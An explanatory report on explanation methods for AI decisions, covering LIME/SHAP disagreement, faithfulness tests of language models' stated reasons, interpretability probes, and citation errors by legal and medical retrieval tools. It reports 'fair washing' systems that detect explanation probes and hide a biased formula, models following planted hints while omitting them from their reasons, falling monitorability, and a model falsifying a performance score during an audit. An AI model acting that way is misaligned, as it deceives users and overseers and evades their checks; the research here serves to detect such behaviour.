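*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses how people can use counterfactual explanations to understand a decision, contest it and alter future decisions.

The program starts with the refused application and the desired result, in this case a risk of 15% or less. It then searches for the smallest change that would achieve the result:

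minimise distance(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≤ 15%

Here x is the real application, x′ is an altered one and f is the lender's model. The developer has to decide how to measure distance, for instance how many points of utilization count as much as £1,000 of income. The user sees a sentence such as "You would have qualified if your credit utilization had been low."

The loan applicant has two counterfactuals of this kind. With low utilization her risk would be 12%, and without the missed payment it would be 14%. Anyone who can run the model can confirm that it gives both figures by entering the changed facts. She can act on the first counterfactual by paying down her cards. She cannot undo a missed payment, but if it is an error in her credit file, she needs the second counterfactual. A lender that shows her only the first gives her no reason to look for the error.

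A counterfactual holds only if everything else stays the same. If she pays off her cards with a new loan, her file will show a new debt and another credit inquiry, and the lender may have updated its model by the time she reapplies. The explanation also describes the model's estimate, which may differ from her real chance of default. Sarpong and Commey warn of a similar confusion about feature shares. Most methods that produce these shares measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

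### When methods disagree about one case

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same case and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such conflicts. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

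The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal records, which have seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which have 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a high rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had almost none (0.001).

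The people who build models did not know how to settle these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of explanations that disagreed. In 86% of responses, participants indicated that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or had no way of choosing. When one of the explanations came from Kernel SHAP, they picked it about two-thirds of the time.

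LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be correct. For the loan applicant, LIME can give high utilization 18 points while SHAP gives it 11, because LIME's figure describes cases very close to hers and SHAP's is an average over the different orders in which the facts can be added. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct without first deciding which mathematical properties it should have. A loan officer can ask a more definite question, such as whether the applicant would qualify with low utilization, and answer it by running the model again.

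A developer can also exploit these methods. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that LIME and SHAP are open to attack, including "fair washing", in which a biased model comes with an innocent-looking explanation. The attack works because both methods use artificial variants, which a system can be built to recognise. A lender could build a system that refuses people from certain neighbourhoods but switches to a harmless formula when it detects an unrealistic applicant, such as the 22-year-old with 30 years of service. LIME and SHAP would then mostly describe the harmless formula, while real applicants got the biased one. A loan officer could not tell this from the explanation, but an auditor could find it by comparing the system's decisions on real applicants.

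### Critics and defenders

Some researchers, including Afroogh, Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues, think these failures rule out using such explanations to win users' trust. An explanation that may be unfaithful can raise a doctor's confidence without giving her a better reason for it. The critics trace much of the field's growth to a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2016 with user trust as its main goal. They also cite a review of 34 explanation systems, which found that most gave shallow and inadequate explanations. Systems that users could interact with and adapt improved understanding most but were the least common. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts certify systems by testing their predictions.

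Leonelli objects that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation made by a different system that has no formal relationship to the model. This is too strong for exact Shapley values, which are calculated from the model's outputs by a fixed formula. But he is right that, in practice, challenging the explanation does not challenge the model. If the loan applicant showed that her 11 points should have been 18, the model would still put her risk at 30%.

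Defenders reply that the methods help developers and validators find faults across many cases, and Afroogh and colleagues accept that they are useful for debugging. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the test posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the websites, at 69.0%. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would therefore have picked the worse classifier. People with no expertise in machine learning were good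 at choosing the better classifier when they compared explanations for six posts.

In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and 10 trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations of those predictions, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The fault was easy to spot because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. A radiologist would find it harder to recognise the faint differences between images from two kinds of X-ray machine.

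Developers can also treat an explanation as something to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues could count the suspicious words, remove them and retrain the classifier, so a misleading explanation would only have wasted some of their time. A physician treating one patient has no other cases to compare and cannot retrain the model. If she accepts a misleading explanation, the patient may get the wrong treatment.

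Orgad and colleagues propose judging explanations by the decisions they make possible, and want researchers to state who can act on their findings. Many techniques require specialist software and direct access to a model's weights. LIME and Kernel SHAP need no such access, but someone has to run the model thousands of times. A clinician can still report an explanation that looks wrong, such as a heat map that highlights the corner of an X-ray, and engineers can use such reports to find out how the model fails.

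## The reasons a language model gives for its own answer

A physician who asks a language model for a diagnosis usually gets reasons with it, or can ask for them. Unlike LIME and SHAP, which calculate their figures from repeated runs of a model, a language model writes its reasons as it writes everything else, one fragment of text at a time. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that this process has no access to information about how the model made its prediction. The reasons may match what produced the answer, but the process doesn't ensure that they do.

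Suppose the physician adds "I suspect a pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the lung) to her request. The model gives that diagnosis and cites the patient's fast heart rate and low oxygen. These are good medical reasons, but the model may have given the diagnosis only because she suggested it, in which case its answer only looks like a second opinion.

### Before the answer, after it, or in a summary

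Reasons a model writes after its answer cannot have caused the answer. By then, the answer is part of the text the model is continuing, so the model tends to write reasons that fit the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Many models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer because the model continues from them. In a long calculation, for example, it can use a subtotal it has already written. But the steps may also have little influence. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs where the answer stayed the same. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Overall similarity is a rough measure, though,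 since adding one "not" can reverse an argument.

Some products hide the full chain of thought and show the user a summary, usually written by a language model. The summary can omit a step or make a muddled argument look orderly, and the user can't compare it with the original. Even an accurate summary describes only the reasoning the model wrote out, which may not be what produced the answer.

### How researchers test stated reasons

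A reader cannot tell from the text whether a model's reasons are faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer, so researchers have to experiment. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and reasons.
2. Change one thing in the input, either by planting a hint or by removing a fact that the reasons mention.
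3. Ask again and see whether the answer changes.
4. Compare the result with the stated reasons.

A model's stated reasons are incomplete if they leave out a hint planted in the prompt that changed its answer. A fact included in those reasons may not have mattered if the answer stays the same after the fact is removed.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They steered models' answers with irrelevant features of the prompt that the models' explanations never mentioned. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* reports that Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models made up reasons to fit their answers even with ordinary prompts, though the rates varied widely between commercial models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Reasoning Models Don't Always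 Say What They Think* (2025), a study of models that reason before they answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the studies that found written reasoning to be an unreliable guide to how models reach their answers.

### Tests on medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Without a hint, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", naming a wrong option. GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

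GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others. A physician reading Claude's explanation would at least have had some chance of noticing the problem. The researchers searched the explanations for words that referred to the hint, so they may have missed subtle acknowledgements. An exam hint is also blunter than anything in a normal patient record, although a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis comes close.

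One of the older tricks did not work. The researchers showed the models three examples in which the correct answer was always option B, then asked a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

Tests that remove facts are harder to interpret. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues required each reasoning step to include a quotation of the part of the question it relied on. They blanked out one quotation at a time, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test with six other models and 150 exam questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts.

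One of their cases was a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini predicted low parathyroid hormone, a sign of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features from the case, but changed to a bowel abnormality when they removed the heart defect.

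Bolla and colleagues conclude that the model added the facial features afterwards as a justification. But a well-supported diagnosis should survive the loss of one finding. If the facial features and the heart findings each pointed to DiGeorge syndrome, removing either one might not change the answer, even if the model had used both. This could also explain why removing a concept changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21.2% against 39.8%), a difference the researchers attribute to shortcuts. Changes in wording can instead make a concept look more important than it was. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer about the newborn when the researchers reworded the case without changing any clinical facts.

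Herrewijnen and colleagues raise similar objections. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a single comma can change its output. The model may also answer from general knowledge when the relevant facts are missing. The results with hints are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because random variation would not make three-quarters of the answers match the hinted option.

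Asking a second model is a weak check on the first one's reasons. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. So a doctor who finds that two models agree on an answer has not confirmed either model's reasons.

### Tests on legal and financial questions

In law, the stated reason is often an authority, such as a statute or an earlier case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the authority it names. They gave seven openly available models the facts of human rights cases and asked whether those facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life. Then they asked the same question about the same facts under Article 3, which prohibits torture. If prison staff read a detainee's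 medical letters, for instance, the answer should probably be yes for Article 8 and no for Article 3.

Across all the study's tasks, the models named the right authority, as instructed, in 67% to 100% of their answers. On this pair of articles, they changed their verdicts in only 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Some verdicts should stay the same, because a case may violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore also looked at 12 contract questions for which the correct answer did change with the clause, and the models changed their verdicts in 50% to 67% of those cases. Part of the shortfall is ordinary error, since the models' accuracy on the full contract task was 58% to 77%. Twelve questions is also a very small sample.

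The researchers also replaced the name of a cited US case with "Doe v. Roe" and asked the models to choose the correct legal holding. At most 22% of the choices changed. This may be reasonable, because the rest of the excerpt may have been enough to identify the holding. Still, a lawyer cannot assume a conclusion rests on a case just because the memo names the case.

Training can make a model's conclusions depend more on the relevant facts. For *JPO* (2026), legal experts edited one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. A small general-purpose model changed its cited article, charge or sentence in the expected direction in 43% of cases. Training on worked examples raised this to 61%, and the paper's own method raised it to 83%. The test measures changes in the model's conclusions but does not check every reason it gives for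 them.

Lenders may also use a language model to explain another model's score in words. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined one such text about a borrower with a 94% estimated risk of default. The text attributed the risk to the borrower's age, income and plan to use the loan for a business venture. According to the feature shares computed for the score, all three had lowered the risk. The text did not mention the largest factor by far, the size of the loan, which equalled the borrower's annual income. This is a single case, but a loan officer who passed on these reasons would have misinformed the borrower. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a verification step for such texts. Here, a simple program could have checked each "raises" or "lowers" against the sign of the computed share.

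When the language model itself makes the prediction, researchers can compute SHAP values for that prediction and compare them with the model's stated reasons. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) did this with three small models on bankruptcy and loan data. SHAP has its own problems, so a mismatch does not prove that the stated reasons are wrong. The predictions were also poor, with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.67 on loan repayment, so even perfectly faithful reasons would have explained a weak prediction.

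### Evidence that stated reasons are informative

Hint tests can show that an explanation left something out, but they reveal little about whether the rest is useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests become less informative as models learn to resist the hints. They instead ask whether a model's reasons help someone predict what it will do in a similar case. If a model gives a patient's age as its reason for answering that he probably has heart disease, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

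The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including patients with possible heart disease and women at risk of recurring breast cancer. Five other language models predicted each answer to the second case, first without the stated reasons and then with them. The score is:

(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the reasons and 79% with them, the reasons would have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a score of 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own reasons helped more than reasons written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's reasons contain some information about its behaviour that an outsider could not supply.

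However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The predictors were language models, so a busy clinician might learn less from the same explanations.

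These results are compatible with the hint tests, because a model's reasons can be informative on average and still omit the influence that made a particular answer wrong. The problem does not seem to be disappearing with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which means roughly that overseers are less able to detect problems from its written reasoning.

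### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for evidence missing from its written reasons. One method is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of the network influence one another between the prompt and the answer. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

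A newer method, the Jacobian lens, links patterns of activity inside a language model to a list of words the model is inclined to use, even if it never writes them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by measuring how small changes in that activity affect the words the model produces then or later, and averaging the results over 1,000 prompts.

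In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the network, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is direct evidence that the pattern helped to produce the answer, evidence that a written explanation cannot provide.

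In another example, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to know the risk. Patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared while the model was still processing the message. If a medical chatbot failed to warn such a user, its developer could check whether these patterns had appeared to help find the fault. Anthropic also used the lens in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model falsified a performance score while the pattern for "manipulation" was active.

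Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. When the researchers removed the activity the lens detects, Claude could barely do multi-step reasoning but still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Some answers may therefore depend mostly on activity the lens does not show.

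A hospital or law firm that uses a model through a vendor's website cannot run these methods, because it has no access to the model's internals. The results are also in the wrong form for most professional decisions. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which they consider too vague even for a developer. Even if a clinician could use the lens and saw the word "dangerous", she would still have to look up the maximum dose, which she could do without the lens.

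### Judging the argument on its merits

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's reasons as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is too strict when the reader can check the whole argument. A mathematical proof is valid if every step follows, however the model found it. Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check.

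A lawyer can check much of a legal argument in the same way. Suppose a model's memo claims that a tenant may end her lease because her heating has failed and a statute requires working heating and lets tenants leave if the landlord does not repair it. Her lawyer can read the statute and the lease and confirm that the landlord ignored her complaints. If everything holds, it doesn't matter whether the model reasoned its way to the conclusion or imitated a similar memo. The main danger is that the memo omits something, such as a later case that limited the tenant's right, so the lawyer still has to search for authority against her client.

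This kind of checking requires expertise. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The laypeople rated all three favourably and gave them similar scores for trustworthiness and ease of understanding.

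A clinician can often check a diagnosis, but the evidence has to come from the patient. In the newborn's case, a blood test could show whether parathyroid hormone was low, whatever the model's reasons were.

A prognosis is much harder to judge by its reasons. Suppose a model writes that a woman with heart failure has a 70% chance of dying within a year because she is 84, her kidneys are failing and she has been in hospital twice since spring. Her cardiologist can confirm all three facts and agree that each one raises the risk. But the text does not show how they add up to 70%, and they would sound just as convincing next to a figure of 40%. To find out whether the model's estimates are accurate, someone would have to compare them with what happened to many similar patients. If the figure came from a colleague's pessimistic remark in the notes, the reasons might not mention it.

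## Answers with sources that the user can check

A lawyer can check a claim more easily when it comes with a link to the statute or case behind it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two largest US legal research services, sell AI tools that write answers with such links, and general chatbots can do the same with web pages. Both use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a language model before it writes the answer.

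### How an answer gets its links

Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a tenant may end a lease because the heating has failed.

1. **Query:** the lawyer types the question in ordinary language.
2. **Search:** the software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages with similar numbers. It may also search for keywords.
3. **Passages:** it keeps a handful of the closest matches and ignores the rest.
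4. **Answer:** the language model receives the question and the passages together, and writes a reply.
5. **Links:** the product attaches a link to each source the reply cites.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares answering with the help of a search to taking an open-book exam. A model asked for the year of an obscure case can copy it from the court's record, whereas without the search it may produce a year that merely looks right. But the search doesn't guarantee that each sentence in the answer agrees with the passage it cites.

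### Where retrieval goes wrong

The search may find the wrong passage, because similar words can have different legal meanings. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the tool offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which another judge had decided.

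The passage may also be out of date. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. The linked case was real and no court had overturned it, but it described an older decision that the Supreme Court had since overruled.

Sometimes the model cites the right source but misreports it. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had decided. According to another answer, a court had recognised players' rights in what they created in an online game, but the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found the same problem in both companies' tools. In the defender's example, an answer about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity sounds reasonable and cites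 a case, but the case does not support it.

Retrieval makes invented sources less likely but does not rule them out. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was accurate only in that the links opened real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would also meet that standard.

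### Tests of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools between March and May 2024, using 202 questions registered in advance. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, and 70 depended on a place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. Another 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers checked each answer against the law and the answer's sources. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained even one false or wrongly sourced statement. They counted refusals and correct answers without a source as incomplete.

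| Tool (2024 version) | Accurate, with a valid source | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it left so many questions without a full answer. Nearly half of its full answers contained a hallucination. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates do not measure how often the tools failed in everyday use, and the companies have since changed their products.

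Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while 61% of Westlaw's involved a reasoning error, often about documents that seemed relevant. A lawyer who followed Westlaw's links and read the documents could therefore often have found the mistake.

A later test was much more favourable to AI. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, gave 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist products and a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored within four points of each other and were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). However, the test did not include the market leaders, according to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

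*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw and Lexis on a harder kind of task. Both companies sell a tool that compares the law of all fifty states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The correct answers came from a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Half of Westlaw's "yes" answers were wrong, and Lexis found only 29% of the state laws it should have found.

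The researchers also built a rival tool, which scored 83%. When they investigated its apparent errors, they found 135 laws that the government's attorneys had missed, and the corrected score was 92%. They did not recheck the commercial tools as fully, so the true gap may be smaller. But only five of the 47 disputed "yes" answers they checked from Westlaw were correct. Westlaw's tool also limited each question to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut much of the context.

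Evidence is mixed on whether newer models invent fewer sources. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not consistently decline. GPT-5.1, which is no longer a current model, produced more of them than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis of 20 models, reported by *Nature*, in which the newest almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. That analysis was published as a blog post without peer review, and academic papers may be easier to cite correctly than court cases. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers only particular tools on a particular task. A law firm choosing a product may therefore find no test of the version on sale.

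### Medical answers

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a program that splits a chatbot's answer into single statements and uses a language model to judge whether the cited pages support each one. Doctors independently assessed some of the results. Across seven models and 800 medical questions, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support.

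A statement may be true even if the source cited for it does not support it. A chatbot might give the right dose of a drug but link to a page that does not mention the dose. A physician who opens the link will see that she has to look elsewhere. A source that nearly supports the claim is more dangerous. If the chatbot says that a drug is safe in pregnancy and cites a real safety trial, she has to read far enough to learn whether the trial included pregnant women.

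Even when a link works, the paper it leads to may cite sources that don't exist. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University quoted by UA.News, warned that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more researchers use language models, including old ones.

### The cost of checking

A low error rate for each citation can still make a whole document unreliable. If each of 20 citations has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

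1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46, or 46%

At a 1% error rate, the chance that a memo contains a wrong citation is still 18%. To bring it below 5%, the tool would have to get no more than about one citation in 390 wrong. Real errors are probably not independent, since one bad search can spoil several citations at once. For the same error rate, more memos would then be free of errors, but the faulty memos would contain more errors on average.

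How long those errors take to find depends on their type. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches common mistakes to the checks that catch them. The table below does the same, with invented but plausible times.

| Check | Error it can catch | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation in a database | The case does not exist | 1 minute per citation |
| Look it up in a citator, which tracks later decisions | A court has overturned the case | 1 minute per citation |
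| Read the relevant part of the case | The case does not support the claim | 10 minutes per citation |
| Search again without the AI tool | The answer omits an important case | 1 hour per memo |

Suppose a lawyer would need eight hours to research and write a memo by hand, including reading the cases. With an AI tool, she spends 10 minutes getting a draft, 12 minutes checking each citation, an hour searching for missing cases and 40 minutes on corrections. A memo with 20 citations takes 5 hours and 50 minutes, which saves her a little over two hours, but one with 31 citations saves her no time. Long answers therefore take more time to use than they appear to. In the 2024 test, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219.

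If she only looked up whether the cases existed, she would finish the 20-citation memo in 70 minutes, so she would be strongly tempted to stop there. Software makes this check even faster. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers developers a service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. The service cannot tell whether a real case supports the point, and Hicks writes that this still takes a careful read. Magesh and colleagues say the resulting choice is between checking every claim by hand, which reduces the time saved, and using the AI tools without knowing their specific risks.

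### The court record since 2023

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

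The English High Court dealt with two cases together in its *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that the duty also covers research they receive from others. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the UK by October 2026.

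*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 such cases worldwide by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell during the year from 462 to 435 to 376, which Charlotin largely credits to better AI models and tools. The fall followed a steep rise. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

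The database covers decisions in which a court discussed the problem, so it cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors. It probably also overstates the share of errors that are invented cases, because courts notice those most easily. Legal Reader describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were false descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

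Most of the people involved represented themselves. In October 2026, Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, counted 885 US entries for such people and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most entries do not name the AI tool, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers.

Judges and their staff make the same mistakes. In October 2026 a US appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case in which the judge's order had cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The judge called the errors "clerical", but the appeals court disagreed.

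### The duty to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), as Vaquill AI quotes it, makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. This is sensible in principle, since a tool that rarely fails needs less supervision, but a lawyer can apply the opinion only if she knows how often her tool fails. When Magesh and colleagues wrote in 2024, no legal AI company had published that information.

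Courts have since set a simpler standard. *Farris* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, another US appeals court, involved a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the court as saying that lawyers must verify their citations and the claims they support "no matter the tools attorneys use". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state changed its court rules in 2026 to require that filings include verification that the authorities exist and are accurately cited. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty.

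Penalties vary widely. Among the US entries for lawyers in Vaquill AI's count that list a dollar amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel only reminded the lawyer to take care, while one judge dissented. Lawyers who promptly admit the error tend to receive lighter penalties. In *Fletcher* (2026), the Fifth Circuit ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

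### Why lawyers did not check

Lawyers can check whether a case exists in about a minute, so the time needed to check does not explain why they cite invented ones. Court records suggest several other reasons, but these come mostly from lawyers defending themselves before a judge, who may have left out less flattering ones.

The lawyers in *Mata* said their limited research subscription made it difficult to find federal decisions. This excuse is weaker now that anyone can look up a citation for free on the Free Law Project's website.

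Others trusted someone else's work, as the solicitor in *Ayinde* did when he relied on his client's research. A lawyer who pays for a product advertised as free of hallucinations may reasonably think that the vendor has already done the checking. Other lawyers may use AI without setting out to. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search.

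Experience with a fairly accurate tool can also teach people not to check. If 3% of citations are wrong, a lawyer who carefully checks ten has a 74% chance of finding no error, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that fluent, human-sounding text adds to this overreliance, a pattern related to automation bias. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, in which counsel defended himself over 23 fake citations by telling the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. This did not persuade the court, and he had to pay $5,000 for the fake citations, many of which dated from after he had learned of the problem.

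### What a link cannot reveal

A user who checks every cited source can still miss what the answer left out. In the survey by Afane and colleagues, 38 states had a second way of calculating whether a worker with low recent wages qualifies for benefits. Lexis+ AI listed only 15. A lawyer could have confirmed all 15 by reading the statutes, but nothing in the answer would have led her to the other 23. If her client worked in one of those 23 states, she might have wrongly told him he did not qualify.

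Asking the question differently can expose some omissions. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. Human researchers omit things too. The government's survey, which took a team of attorneys six months, missed 135 laws.

A product's design can hide the sources that a reader most needs to see. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes based a statement on an overruled case without citing that case. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case marked as bad law. The reader then saw no link for a statement that was among the most likely to be false.

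An answer can also cite the right cases but give them the wrong weight. According to Lexis+ AI, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not settled what an employee must prove when she claims that her employer punished her for taking medical leave. It cited one case on one side and two on the other. All three were real, but the first was a recent decision by the appeals court itself. The other two were older rulings by lower courts, which must follow the appeals court, so there was no real disagreement. To see this, a reader has to compare the dates and know which courts bind the others.

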